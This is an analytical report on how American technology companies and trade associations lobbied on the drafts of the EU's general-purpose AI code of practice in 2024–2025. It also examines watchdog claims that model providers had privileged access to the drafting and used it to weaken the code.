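# AmCham EU and Big Tech lobbying on the EU general-purpose AI code of practice, 2024–2025

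## What the code is, how it was drafted and who lobbied on it

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the code") is a voluntary document that tells companies how they can meet some of their duties under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act ("the Act"), in force since August 2024. It covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can do many different tasks and which other firms can build into their products. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code between September 2024 and July 2025. The AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, appointed them, organised the work and now oversees the companies concerned.

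American technology companies and trade associations that lobby for them, including AmCham EU and CCIA Europe, objected that drafts of the code required more than the Act does. Two watchdog groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, objected that the same companies had privileged access to the drafting process and used it to weaken the text. Both complaints could be true, since a draft can go beyond the law on one point and be weakened by lobbying on another. Checking either complaint starts with the Act, which covers these matters briefly and leaves a lot open.

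### What the Act requires

A company that develops a general-purpose AI model and places it on the EU market is a model provider. Every model provider has four main duties, listed in the European Commission's *Article 53*, an online edition of that article as it stood on 27 July 2026:

- It must keep technical documentation of the model, including how it trained and tested the model, and hand this to the AI Office or national authorities on request.
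- It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, and to meet their own duties under the Act.
- It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. In particular, it must detect and respect notices by which rightsholders reserve their works from data mining.
- It must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

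Models released under a free and open-source licence, with public weights and architecture, are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose systemic risk.

Systemic risk is the Act's term for a large-scale risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The artificialintelligenceact.eu page *Article 55* reproduces the definition, which covers significant effects on the EU market that come from a model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to, for example, public health, security and fundamental rights. As a first test, the Act presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), according to the European Commission's questions and answers on the final code.

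Article 55 gives the providers of these models four further duties. They must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it fail or misbehave); assess and reduce the systemic risks it may create; report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. Each duty takes up a single clause. The evaluation clause refers to "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" but leaves open whether the provider may run every test itself or must also bring in outside evaluators (external assessment). Some readers were going to see any answer to such a question as an addition to the law, while others would see it as a loophole.

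Article 56 leaves these questions to codes of practice. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 56*, the AI Office and the AI Board, a body of member state representatives, should aim for codes that cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. A code should address the type and nature of systemic risks and set out procedures for managing them in proportion to their severity and probability. It should contain commitments or measures, with performance indicators "as appropriate", and take account of the interests of all interested parties, including the people the technology affects.

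The same article treats those parties differently. The AI Office may invite model providers and national authorities "to participate in the drawing-up" of a code, whereas civil society organisations, academics, other industry and independent experts "may support the process". This wording gives some legal basis for a special role for providers, but it does not settle how large that role should be or how far the others' involvement may be limited.

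Codes of practice were added to the AI Act late, during the 2023 negotiations. The Dutch research and campaign group SOMO traces them to lobbying. It writes in *Innovation or irrelevance* that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft travelled to Europe to meet senior policymakers, and that France, Germany and Italy then turned against strict binding rules for general-purpose AI models and pushed for self-regulation through codes of conduct. The sequence suggests that lobbying had an effect, though France and Germany also had their own model developers to protect. SOMO goes too far in writing that this version prevailed, because the duties in Articles 53 and 55 are binding and only the use of the code to meet them is voluntary.

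### What a company gains by signing

A model provider may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until there is a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The standard would carry more legal weight, because a company that follows one is presumed to conform to the law. Signatories to the code get no such presumption. The preamble to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) stated that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

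The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they keep to the code, and promises them "increased trust". It also said that the AI Office would treat a company as acting in good faith even if it did not carry out every commitment immediately after signing. The Commission could fine model providers only from 2 August 2026, a year after their legal duties took effect.

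A company that does not sign has to show by other adequate means that it complies, and report its measures to the AI Office. The Commission expects it to explain why those measures suffice, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the measures in the code. The company may also face more requests for information and for access to its models. The Commission says the code creates no new obligations, which is legally correct, but providers had good reason to care about its content even if they did not plan to sign, because the AI Office can still use it as a benchmark.

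Providers also had bargaining power. Signing was voluntary, and a signatory can withdraw at any time. If the largest companies had stayed out, the AI Office would have had to judge each one's own arrangements separately, work the code was meant to spare it. Under the original plan, described in the European Commission's (2024) call for participants, providers could declare at a closing plenary whether they would envisage using the code. The plan gave no other group an equivalent opportunity.

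The Commission had some leverage over companies that dragged out the talks. If no code was ready by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office found it inadequate, the Commission could set common rules by implementing act, a binding decision that puts a law into effect. Companies that delayed therefore risked getting rules they had less chance to shape. But this fallback did not cover an adequate code that the big providers declined to sign. In that case the Commission had only a vaguer power to approve the code and give it "general validity within the Union", and the Act did not explain what this would mean for non-signatories. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act from July 2026, has since replaced Article 56(6), which contained that power. The new wording on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database, provides only for the Commission to assess a code's adequacy, taking "utmost account"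 of the AI Board's opinion. The power was still in place during the drafting, but its effect on the negotiations is hard to judge.

### From the consultation to the final text

The AI Office opened the process on 30 July 2024 with a public consultation and a call for participants. Model providers could apply, as could companies that build on their models, industry associations, civil society groups, rightsholders and academics. The consultation drew 427 submissions. On 30 September the participants met online for a kick-off plenary, and the AI Office divided the work among four working groups:

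| Working group | Subject | Chair or co-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver, Alexander Peukert |
| 2 | Assessing systemic risk | Matthias Samwald |
| 3 | Technical measures against systemic risk | Yoshua Bengio |
| 4 | Company governance of systemic risk | Marietje Schaake |

These five and eight vice-chairs made up the thirteen experts, called "the chairs" here. The AI Office chose them for their expertise and independence, which included having no financial interests in the matter. They drafted the code, and everyone else, including the big companies, could only try to persuade them. Three of the four groups worked on rules for models with systemic risk, and the chairs wrote on the assumption that only a small number of companies would ever have such models. Most of the drafting effort therefore went into duties that would apply to only a few firms.

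Each round worked in much the same way. The chairs published a draft, took questions and comments in working group meetings, collected written feedback and revised the text. They also met model providers in separate workshops that were closed to the other participants. The watchdogs' complaint later centred on these workshops.

The first draft appeared on 14 November 2024. The opening statement of the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gave participants two weeks, until noon on 28 November, to respond in writing, and 354 submissions came in. The second draft followed on 19 December. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) described its new structure of objectives, commitments and measures, with preliminary examples of performance indicators. Comments were due by 15 January 2025, so most of the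 writing time fell over the Christmas holidays. Two of that week's five working group meetings took place after the deadline. The chairs received 336 submissions on the second draft.

The third draft was planned for the week of 17 February but came out on 11 March, with two commitments for all model providers and sixteen more for those whose models pose systemic risk. It dropped the performance indicators, and the chairs told participants not to expect them back. Two full drafting rounds had passed by the time the European Commission's announcement, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), mentioned that the chairs planned additional workshops for civil society organisations and for companies that build on the models. Written comments closed on 30 March.

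Deadlines of two to four weeks for a long technical text probably favoured organisations with full-time policy staff, whatever the formal rules on participation. But everybody was short of time, because the Act required a finished code by 2 May 2025, nine months after it entered into force. The chairs missed that date by about ten weeks. The final version of 10 July has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

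The AI Office, rather than the chairs, prepared two related documents. One was the template for the public summary of training content, although Article 56 lists that summary's level of detail among the subjects for a code. The other was a set of guidelines on who counts as a provider and which models the rules cover. A company that wanted to narrow its obligations could therefore lobby on more than one text.

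The European Commission's published figures for participation count different things. Its *AI Office received strong interest for participation* (2024) reported applications from almost 1,000 "organisations and individuals", and its *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) counted nearly 1,000 attendees. Later announcements refer to around 1,000 stakeholders, including member state representatives and international observers, and the questions and answers on the final code give a total of over 1,400 participants. None of these figures counts only organisations. Academics and other experts could apply as individuals, so the number of organisations would be well below 1,000, and figures in the hundreds do not contradict the larger ones.

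Written submissions are a better guide to who did the work. If each came from a different participant, roughly a third of the thousand participants commented on the first draft and slightly fewer on the second. The Commission counted over 1,600 submissions and 40 workshops over the whole process. The consultation and the first two drafts account for 1,117 of those submissions, which would leave about 500 for the third draft if the Commission counted the same way throughout. Interest seems to have risen as the text neared completion.

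### The associations and their critics

AmCham EU, the American Chamber of Commerce to the European Union, is based in Brussels and lobbies on trade, investment and competitiveness for American companies with business in Europe, in technology and other industries. In *Public consultation on Apply AI Strategy* (2025), submitted on 4 June 2025 to a separate Commission consultation on the adoption of AI, it called simplification of the Act "necessary for the EU to reclaim its competitiveness" and warned that businesses might have to deal with more than 130 authorities. It also wanted the companies that develop and deploy AI to keep a central role as the AI Office put the Act into practice.

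Other American chambers also made statements. AmCham EU, AmCham Ireland and the US Chamber of Commerce in Washington have similar names but are separate organisations, so one chamber's position is not evidence of what the others wanted. AmCham Ireland's *AmCham Response to EU Consultation on Future Proof AI Act* (2024), a contribution to the consultation that opened the drafting, asked for legal clarity, adherence to international standards and a code that could adapt to later developments.

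CCIA Europe is the European arm of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, an American trade association for technology companies. SOMO names Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta among the association's members. All four develop AI models, so CCIA Europe had a more direct stake in the code than a general business chamber did. A member that provided models could comment on a draft in its own name, attend the provider workshops and also have the association send a separate submission.

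According to SOMO, Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million in 2025 on influencing EU technology rules. This figure covers the companies' own spending on all EU technology files, so it gives an idea of their resources but doesn't show how much they or their associations spent on the code.

Corporate Europe Observatory, based in Brussels, and LobbyControl, based in Germany, are non-profit groups that research lobbying and campaign against corporate influence on politics. They were therefore parties to the dispute, much like the trade associations, and had taken a position on corporate lobbying long before the code existed.

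SOMO's account of the Act draws heavily on an interview with Bram Vranken, a researcher and campaigner at Corporate Europe Observatory, so SOMO and Corporate Europe Observatory are not independent sources here. SOMO reports that in the first half of 2025, as the chairs were finishing the code, large technology companies met senior Commission staff more than once per working day on average, most often about AI. By then, AI as a lobbying topic included much more than the code, such as the campaign to simplify the whole Act.

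## The industry's objections to the three drafts, September 2024 to May 2025

The complaint that the code would go beyond the Act predates the first draft. CCIA Europe's *European AI Roundtable Tackles Challenges in Drafting GPAI Code of Practice* (2024), published on 17 October, four weeks before that draft, reports on a meeting of AI firms, academics and officials. At the meeting, the lawyer Yann Padova warned against third-party audits, which the AI Office had mentioned in its consultations although the Act did not require them. CCIA Europe also listed copyright law and internal risk management among the topics outside the Act's scope. This is hard to reconcile with Articles 53 and 55, which impose duties on copyright and systemic risk.

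### The first draft and what the chairs changed

Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce on 11 December, Heiber and Torres (2024) called the first draft "deeply flawed". They feared that companies would have to hand trade secrets to the AI Office, to firms building on their models and perhaps to the public, and doubted that the AI Office could keep the material safe. They also objected to testing by "undefined third parties", to lighter rules for small firms and to differences from the G7 countries' code of conduct for advanced AI. They urged US policymakers to raise the matter with the Europeans. TechNet, another American technology association, found the draft both vague and too strict.

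The chairs accepted some of these objections. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they added notes explaining their changes, and several of these notes credit the providers. Providers had said that publishing their safety reports went beyond the Act, so the chairs let them black out sensitive commercial information. Providers had also feared that sending these reports to the AI Office would become an approval procedure, and the chairs clarified that a report was due only when the model went on the market. They required outside testing before release only in certain cases, and merely encouraged companies to report near-misses (events that almost became serious incidents).

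CCIA Europe's *EU’s GPAI Code* (2024), a press release from the day the second draft appeared, describes that draft as falling short of the first in critical areas. The association wrote that the chairs had revived two ideas lawmakers had explicitly rejected, namely mandatory third-party assessment and different treatment of small and large developers. It warned that developers might not sign without major improvements.

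The claim about small and large developers is wrong, at least in that general form. Recital 109 of the Act, which the chairs quoted in a footnote, calls for "due account of the size of the provider" and simpler ways for small companies to comply. (Recitals are explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law that guide its interpretation but create no duties.) CCIA Europe had a better case when it complained that participants had only ten days to review the first draft, which is correct if it meant working days.

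### The papers for Berlin

Eight digital lobbies told the Commission on 17 January 2025 that the code would add political or legislative requirements the Act did not provide for (Stieffatre, *Digital lobbies believe AI Act’s “overly complex” implementation risks penalising EU*). In February, Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, called the code "unworkable and infeasible" and said Meta would not sign it in that form (Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli, *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook*).

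Outside the formal process, Google and Microsoft also took their objections to the German government, which has a seat on the AI Board. The German parliament's lobby register publishes papers that companies send to officials. Google Germany's entry on the code, *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2024), lists six papers sent between October 2024 and February 2025. The longest ran to 102 pages and went to the economy ministry on 15 January, the day comments on the second draft were due. Microsoft Deutschland's entry, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2024), covers the whole Act and lists four papers sent to the same ministry between December and April.

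On 17 February Google sent the finance ministry a two-page *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*. The company objected to mandatory third-party risk assessments, unclear checks on datasets acquired from others, and "unworkable" opt-outs for rightsholders. It also thought the chairs wanted too much detail on model size, training infrastructure and energy use.

Parts of Google's account are inaccurate and make the chairs' proposals sound harsher than they were. Google asked the chairs to limit the dataset checks to "reasonable efforts", although the second draft already said "reasonable and proportionate efforts". In *AI Act Code of Practice*, a one-page German paper for members of the Bundestag, Google wrote that outside parties would have to assess risks at every step of development. The chairs had proposed outside assessment before release in certain cases and exploratory testing afterwards.

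Microsoft made more precise objections in *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, which went to the economy ministry on 10 February. It asked for two copyright measures, identified by number, to be deleted. It also opposed a fixed percentage of engineering hours for risk assessment, "non-restrictive" access for outside evaluators, and any duty to test how a model behaves in products that others build with it.

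### The third draft

Several of these requests partly succeeded. Google had complained that the performance indicators created perverse incentives, and the chairs dropped them entirely, which was more than Google had asked for. The copyright commitment shrank from eleven measures to six, and the European Commission said the result kept the core of the earlier text in a simpler and clearer form. A single form now covered a model's documentation.

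Kroet's *Industry flags 'serious concerns' with latest draft of EU AI code* quotes Boniface de Champris of the trade association CCIA Europe, who said the draft showed "limited progress from its highly problematic predecessor" and named copyright, trade secrets and external risk assessments as the remaining problems. Elias Papadopoulos of DOT Europe, an association of internet companies, thought the draft somewhat better but complained that third-party assessment was still mandatory before and after release.

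Microsoft's *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, sent to the economy ministry on 8 April, is the most useful of the industry papers, because it ties most of its demands to a measure and suggests amendments. Set beside the earlier papers, it gives a fair idea of what the companies wanted and of what still bothered them by then:

| Demand | Second draft | Objections to the third draft |
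|---|---|---|
| Optional external assessment | Outside assessors before release in certain cases, exploratory testing afterwards (Measures 16.1 and 16.2) | Measures II.11.1 and II.11.2; assessors' access and qualifications in II.4.11 |
| Narrower copyright checks and opt-outs | Checks on acquired datasets and lawful access (2.3, 2.4); several forms of opt-out (2.6, 2.7) | The rules on how rightsholders may express an opt-out |
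| Less disclosure of trade secrets | Details of architecture, data, computing power and energy use (Commitment 1) | Unusual architecture, exact data counts, methods for generating synthetic data, computing power needed to run the model |
| No duties for finished AI systems | Tests for relevant uses of the model, monitoring after release | Tests for such uses; monitoring in II.4.14; "harmful manipulation" on the list of mandatory risks |
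| No reporting of near-misses | Encouraged only (Commitment 17) | Measure II.12.2, which Microsoft read as an obligation |

In April, fifteen national and start-up associations, including Germany's Bitkom and France's Numeum, signed the joint statement *A Code of Practice that works for Europe*. It called the third draft an encouraging but insufficient step and asked for simplification without naming any specific measure. A second joint statement in May, *Putting Simplification into Action*, objected to mandatory third parties in risk assessment, complex reporting, some of the copyright measures and unclear effects on firms that build on the models. It warned that such rules would "deter participation". Its ten signatories included CCIA Europe and DOT Europe, but also the Danish and Swedish business confederations. The complaint had support well beyond the American companies, although those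 companies are often members of national digital associations.

The US government's Mission to the EU also objected, writing to the Commission and several European governments in April. Bertuzzi and Whitford (2025), in *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models*, reported that the Mission opposed adopting the code in its current form. Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice* says the Mission demanded withdrawal, a stronger demand that doesn't fit well with the rest of the reporting. According to Volpicelli and colleagues, the Mission offered its technology experts for further clarification. It also wrote that the code must be improved "to better enable AI innovation", according to Haeck (2025), in *EU sails past deadline to tame AI models amid vocal US opposition*, which suggests it wanted to change the code more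 than to stop it.

Haeck also quotes the Mission's central point, "Several elements in the code are not found in the AI Act", and notes how closely the letter followed the companies' complaints. The companies had asked for this kind of help. Heiber and Torres called for it in December, and in February Kaplan said that Meta would make sure the new administration understood "what we experience". None of this shows who drafted the letter. An AI Office official told Kroet (2025, *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*) that the change of administration had not altered the companies' attitude to the code. The same official attributed the missed May deadline to requests for longer consultations, whereas CCIA Europe blamed months spent debating matters outside the Act.

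### What AmCham EU itself said

AmCham EU does not seem to have published its own statement on any of the three drafts. It did not sign the April or May statements. It is unclear whether it was one of the eight lobbies behind the January statement, because neither Stieffatre's report nor Orgalim's *Joint Industry Statement on the Implementation of the EU AI Act* (2025), which seems to introduce the same text, lists them.

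AmCham EU did publish on related subjects. In a *Joint statement* (2025), dated 28 January, AmCham EU and other associations asked the EU to withdraw a proposed directive on liability for AI. Its consultation response of June 2025 does not mention the code, but asks that the Act not duplicate the Copyright Directive and that rules depend on risk rather than company size. The second request resembles what CCIA Europe and the US Chamber had said about the drafts, but AmCham EU was writing about AI regulation in general. An earlier AmCham EU paper on the proposed Act called self-assessment of conformity "vital". Conformity assessment is a procedure for high-risk AI systems, so the paper does not show AmCham EU's position on who should test general-purpose models. AmCham EU's *Industry calls for ambitious and simplified implementation of the AI Act* (2026), about a statement it signed with 14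 other associations, also deals with other parts of the Act.

AmCham EU may have commented through the AI Office's surveys, or it may have left the subject to its members and to CCIA Europe. Based on the public record, it played at most a minor role in the debate over the code, and the demands in the table came from others.

### Did the drafts go beyond the Act?

The European Commission described the code as a way "to detail out these rules". This is a good answer to those who, like the US Mission, object only that some element of the code is not in the Act, because a code that just repeated Articles 53 and 55 would be no use to the companies that signed it. But each detail has to belong to a duty in the Act, and that duty is much easier to find for some measures than for others.

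The Act does not make clear when external assessment is required. Article 55 leaves open who does the testing, and Recital 114 mentions internal and external testing, "as appropriate". Microsoft's April paper treats this as leaving the choice to the provider. The chairs thought it allowed them to specify when external testing was appropriate. The recital doesn't specify who decides, so either reading is possible. The second draft did not require external testing of every model, a requirement that would have been hard to base on the recital.

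Measure 16.1 of the second draft, loosely described as "mandatory third-party assessment", applied to a given risk only if the provider could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market, or lacked the expertise to do the assessment itself. A provider that searched in good faith but found no qualified assessor could rely on its own tests and explain why. Providers could also reject the assessors' conclusions if they recorded the disagreement.

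CCIA Europe also claimed that lawmakers had explicitly rejected the idea, but this is unproven. Google made a similar claim to the German finance ministry, and de Champris repeated his association's claim in May. None of these statements cites an amendment, a vote or a negotiating text. Article 55 contains no such duty, but that would be true whether lawmakers had rejected it or left the question to the code. Even if they had refused to make it binding, it could still be a sensible part of a voluntary document, including one that might serve as a benchmark.

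Under the third draft, companies releasing models with systemic risk would still need independent outside experts to evaluate them, according to a summary by techUK (2025), a British technology association. Microsoft's proposed amendment would have made this duty much weaker than even the second draft had. It required both situations in Measure 16.1 to apply at once, added the condition that the provider be able to find an assessor, and even then only "encouraged" an external assessment. A company with a large evaluation team of its own would almost never have met those conditions.

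Microsoft's practical argument was stronger than its legal one. It said that there were few expert assessors, methods for checking their work were immature, and requiring external assessment would use up scarce safety resources. The think tank interface drew the opposite conclusion from the same shortage, and the Act did not settle the disagreement. Interface argued that new evaluation organisations would enter the market only if they could count on demand, so it wanted external assessment by default, with an exemption only after a four-week search for an assessor had failed.

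Microsoft also wanted the chairs to drop the qualifications they had set for a company's own evaluation teams, such as a PhD. For outside assessors, it asked them only to reframe the qualifications, because no standards for judging such assessors existed yet. After the first draft, all groups of participants had asked for more detail on which outside assessors would count as adequate, and the chairs now faced criticism for providing it.

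The charge is stronger against the near-miss rule. Article 55 covers serious incidents, which the Act defines as events that lead to death, serious damage or certain other harms, and a near-miss leads to none of these. If Microsoft described Measure II.12.2 correctly, the chairs had turned the second draft's encouragement into a duty with no clear basis in the Act. Microsoft also seems right about computing power, since the Act's documentation rules concern the resources used to develop a model rather than those needed to run it. Google's complaint about energy use is weaker, because the Act requires information on energy consumption and the chairs added only the detail.

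The demand to keep finished AI systems out of the code is harder to judge. The Act regulates such systems separately, but Article 55 refers to risks from the "use" of a model as well as its development. Risks from use are difficult to assess without considering what people will build with the model.

Most of the second draft's copyright provisions had a basis in the Act. Article 53 requires providers to identify and respect opt-outs, "including through state-of-the-art technologies". Measure 2.6 applied this to robots.txt, a file listing the parts of a website that automated crawlers should leave alone, and Measure 2.7 to other machine-readable notices. Measure 2.4, one of the two that Microsoft wanted deleted, concerned lawful access to protected works, which the Copyright Directive already requires for data mining. The chairs mainly added that providers should make an effort to ensure their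 access was lawful and keep documents to prove it. Microsoft said this reversed the burden of proof.

Other measures had a weaker link to Article 53, which requires a copyright policy but not a published summary of it or a complaints procedure for rightsholders. Google's objection that the rules would reach training outside Europe was in effect an objection to Recital 106, which applies the copyright duty wherever the training takes place. Microsoft had a fair point on this in February, when it criticised the chairs for treating recitals as enforceable articles. Two months later, Microsoft relied on a recital in its own case on external assessment, though to resist a duty rather than create one.

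The third draft seems to have resolved some of these objections. In April Microsoft no longer asked for the dataset and access checks to be deleted, and its only copyright request concerned the form of opt-outs. The chairs also made complaints easier to refuse. The second draft let companies take steps against frequent complaints that were "manifestly unfounded", and the third, as ActuIA quotes it, also let them turn down excessive ones.

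Other participants thought the chairs had conceded too much. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) wrote that the third draft drastically limited transparency. Lawmakers who had helped shape the Act told Fortune (2025) that they feared the rules would be watered down, and some opposed removing large-scale discrimination from the mandatory risks.

Rightsholders also attacked the copyright text that the companies found too demanding. Fifteen of their organisations had warned the Commission in January that the second draft contradicted copyright law. After the third draft appeared, Iacob Gammeltoft of News Media Europe, which represents 2,700 news brands, told Kroet that it raised the question "whether no code is better than this code". He objected mainly to the word "efforts", which Google had wanted to see more of. He argued that copyright law requires a company to have lawful access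 to a work, not just to try to get it.

He was right about copyright law, but the code could not change that law, and the chairs had stated in the second draft that the law applied in full. A company that made every effort the code asked for could therefore still face a claim from the owner of a protected work if it copied the work unlawfully.

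## The report alleging privileged access, April 2025, and the replies to it

On 30 April 2025, two days before the code was due, the two watchdog groups published a joint investigation, Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. They argued that large technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" from early in the drafting and used them to get a much weaker code. Official documents confirm much of what the groups wrote about access, but their claim that this access weakened the code is harder to prove.

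The groups interviewed insiders and analysed lobby papers. The named interviewees included Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a fundamental rights organisation, Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council and Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain. Others were anonymous, including a source at an AI governance non-profit. None of the interviewees whose background the groups give was a chair or worked for a model provider or the AI Office, so the account of the provider workshops seems to come largely from people who did not attend them. The groups asked the Commission and the AI Office for comment but had received no answer when they published. They do not mention asking the companies or the chairs.

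### Who could talk to the chairs

According to the groups, the AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations and invited the model providers among them to dedicated workshops with the chairs. Fifteen American companies made up nearly half of the reported invitees, which implies a total of just over thirty. The list included Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple and Amazon, as well as OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face and European developers such as Mistral AI and Silo AI.

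The other 350 or so organisations, including European companies and civil society groups, could comment in writing and attend plenaries and working group meetings. In those meetings they could not unmute themselves or write in a chat. They submitted questions beforehand on Slido, an online platform where others could vote for them, and the AI Office normally took the ten most popular. Sources told the groups that the office sometimes avoided controversial questions. Such voting favours participants who can organise support, which Pfister Fetz said was hard. She asked for a full list of participants, never got one, and wrote down names from the screen to look up later. People could apply for speaking slots, but the deadline could fall before they had seen the document they wanted to discuss.

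Sources also said that participants never received minutes of the provider workshops, despite a commitment to share them. This may be the most damaging procedural complaint, because the minutes would have let everyone else see what the providers were asking for and respond.

Civil society organisations had long asked for their own workshop. They got one after the third draft, but van der Geest said the organisers told them only minor changes were still possible. Reporters Without Borders walked out of the process. Others stayed because they feared the code would be weaker without them, though one representative worried that their presence let the drafters "rubber stamp" the result.

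In their opening statement to the third draft, which the European Commission published with the text, the chairs listed workshops for providers among the key features of the process but did not list any for civil society. On its web page for the draft, the Commission offered dedicated workshops to providers and member states, while those for civil society were still only planned.

The Commission rejected the groups' charge. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier, whom Kroet quotes in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, said that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants could engage "through the same channels". The second claim is wrong, because most participants could not use the provider workshops. Whether the workshops amounted to favouring depends on whether providers had a good claim to this separate access.

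Providers had some claim to greater access, because Article 56 gives them a larger part in the drafting than most others. Only they could sign the code, only they would have to carry out the duties, and they knew most about how their models worked. The chairs were also free to hold separate meetings with anyone who asked. Farrell himself thought the arrangement "could be seen as a compromise", because the Act did not oblige the AI Office to include civil society. But these reasons do not explain why the minutes stayed private, or why civil society got its workshop only when the text was nearly finished.

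Google, by contrast, complained to the Commission in a private meeting in January 2025 that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". This was true by head count, since providers made up roughly one in twelve organisations. But the chairs decided what went into the text, without a vote by participants, so time with the chairs mattered more than numbers, and Google's private meeting with the Commission was itself a form of access.

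Time with the chairs did not guarantee results, however. In *EU AI Act*, its comments on the third draft, Hugging Face was still unhappy with the list of systemic risks it had criticised since the first draft.

Google and Microsoft do not seem to have responded to the report in public. The chairs could say little about the workshops because they had signed a declaration not to disclose details of the drafting until July 2030 without the AI Office's written approval. In their opening statement, which predates the report, they stressed their independence and said they were trying to make the process "as transparent and accessible to stakeholders as possible".

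### How discrimination became an optional risk

The groups' main example of influence is a change to the list of systemic risks that providers would have to assess. Google and Microsoft both asked, in identical wording, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to become an optional risk, and it became optional in the third draft.

Accounts of the second draft differ. In a policy brief for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, wrote that it already treated large-scale discrimination as optional. This is a mistake. The second draft, as the European Commission released it, named five risks that signatories "commit to treating" as systemic:

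- cyber offence
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- large-scale, harmful manipulation
- large-scale, illegal discrimination
- loss of human oversight

A weaker tier below these, "additional risks for consideration", included privacy infringements and other risks to fundamental rights, and is probably the source of the mistake.

The third draft added discrimination to the optional risks. A provider had to consider it only if it was reasonably foreseeable, and to select it for further assessment only if it was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities, meaning those at or above the level of the most advanced models. Van der Geest objected that providers would decide for themselves what was foreseeable.

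The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, described the consequences in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). For each mandatory risk, a provider had to define what level it would consider unacceptable and have a process for deciding not to release a model if its safeguards were insufficient. Neither requirement applied to an optional risk that the provider had not selected, and outside assessors did not have to look for risks the provider had left out.

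Civil society organisations, among them the children's rights group 5Rights, Article 19 and the Ada Lovelace Institute, protested in an open letter to Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen, CDT's *Civil society’s urgent warning*. They objected to the "downgrading" of fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. They were right about discrimination, but abuse material and intimate images were already in the weaker tier of the second draft. Under that draft, the code's signatories would still have had to consider these two risks every time, so the third draft loosened the rule but did not take them off the mandatory list.

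The order of events fits the watchdogs' explanation that the companies asked for the change and got it. The identical wording shows that two competitors worked together or copied from a common text, perhaps a trade association's. It does not show that their request persuaded the chairs, who gave their own reasons.

According to CDT, the third draft called the optional risks serious but "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", such as the EU's data protection law and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. The chairs also held that a systemic risk must result from a model's high-impact capabilities. This view has a basis in the Act's definition, which covers only risks specific to such capabilities. The second draft had traced discrimination to "model propensities", or tendencies rather than capabilities, so discrimination already fitted the definition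 awkwardly. The AI Office had also added a note to that draft warning that the list of risks might belong in the Office's own guidelines, so the list was unsettled before anyone had commented on that version.

CDT disputed both reasons. On the definition, it noted that the Act counts harm to fundamental rights among the effects of systemic risk, and that Recital 110 names harmful bias and discrimination. It also cited research finding that larger models understood African American English better but were more prejudiced against it, which suggests that discrimination can grow with capability. These are good arguments for including discrimination, but CDT was wrong to treat the link to high-impact capabilities as an extra condition, because the Act includes that link.

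CDT's answer on the other laws is stronger. Most of the Act's protections for fundamental rights apply to finished AI systems, and many systems built on these models will not count as high-risk. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A firm that builds a recruitment tool on another company's model may be unable to remove a bias that came with the model. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, argued similarly for rules on the models themselves. She compared models to car engines, for which regulators set safety standards instead of separately certifying every car built with them.

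The letter to Virkkunen quotes another reason from the chairs' explainer on the draft. The chairs had drawn on safety frameworks already common in the industry to keep compliance simple. The signatories replied that many of these frameworks, including Meta's and Google's, left out bias and discrimination. If so, the companies influenced the list through their existing practice, whether or not their lobby papers had any effect.

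The lobbying may well have contributed to the change, particularly since the chairs needed the companies to sign the code. But the chairs had a respectable legal reason to make the change anyway, and the groups produced no document linking it to the request.

### Other changes and the lobby papers

The groups saw the change on discrimination as part of a pattern in which "obligations changed to encouragements". Some of the copyright text did change in this way. The second draft committed signatories to publishing a summary of their copyright policy, and the third, in the European Commission's version, only encouraged them to do so.

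In another example, the groups complained that the third draft had reduced "due diligence" on other parties' datasets to "reasonable efforts", but the second draft had already called for no more than that. The bigger concession was in what providers had to check. Under the second draft, they would have tried to find out whether a dataset complied with copyright law, whereas the third only required them to ask whether its collectors had used crawlers that obeyed robots.txt.

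External assessment does not fit the pattern. It was one of the industry's main objections, but the third draft still required it unless a model could be "deemed sufficiently safe". CDT, which otherwise criticised that draft harshly, welcomed the requirement as stronger than before.

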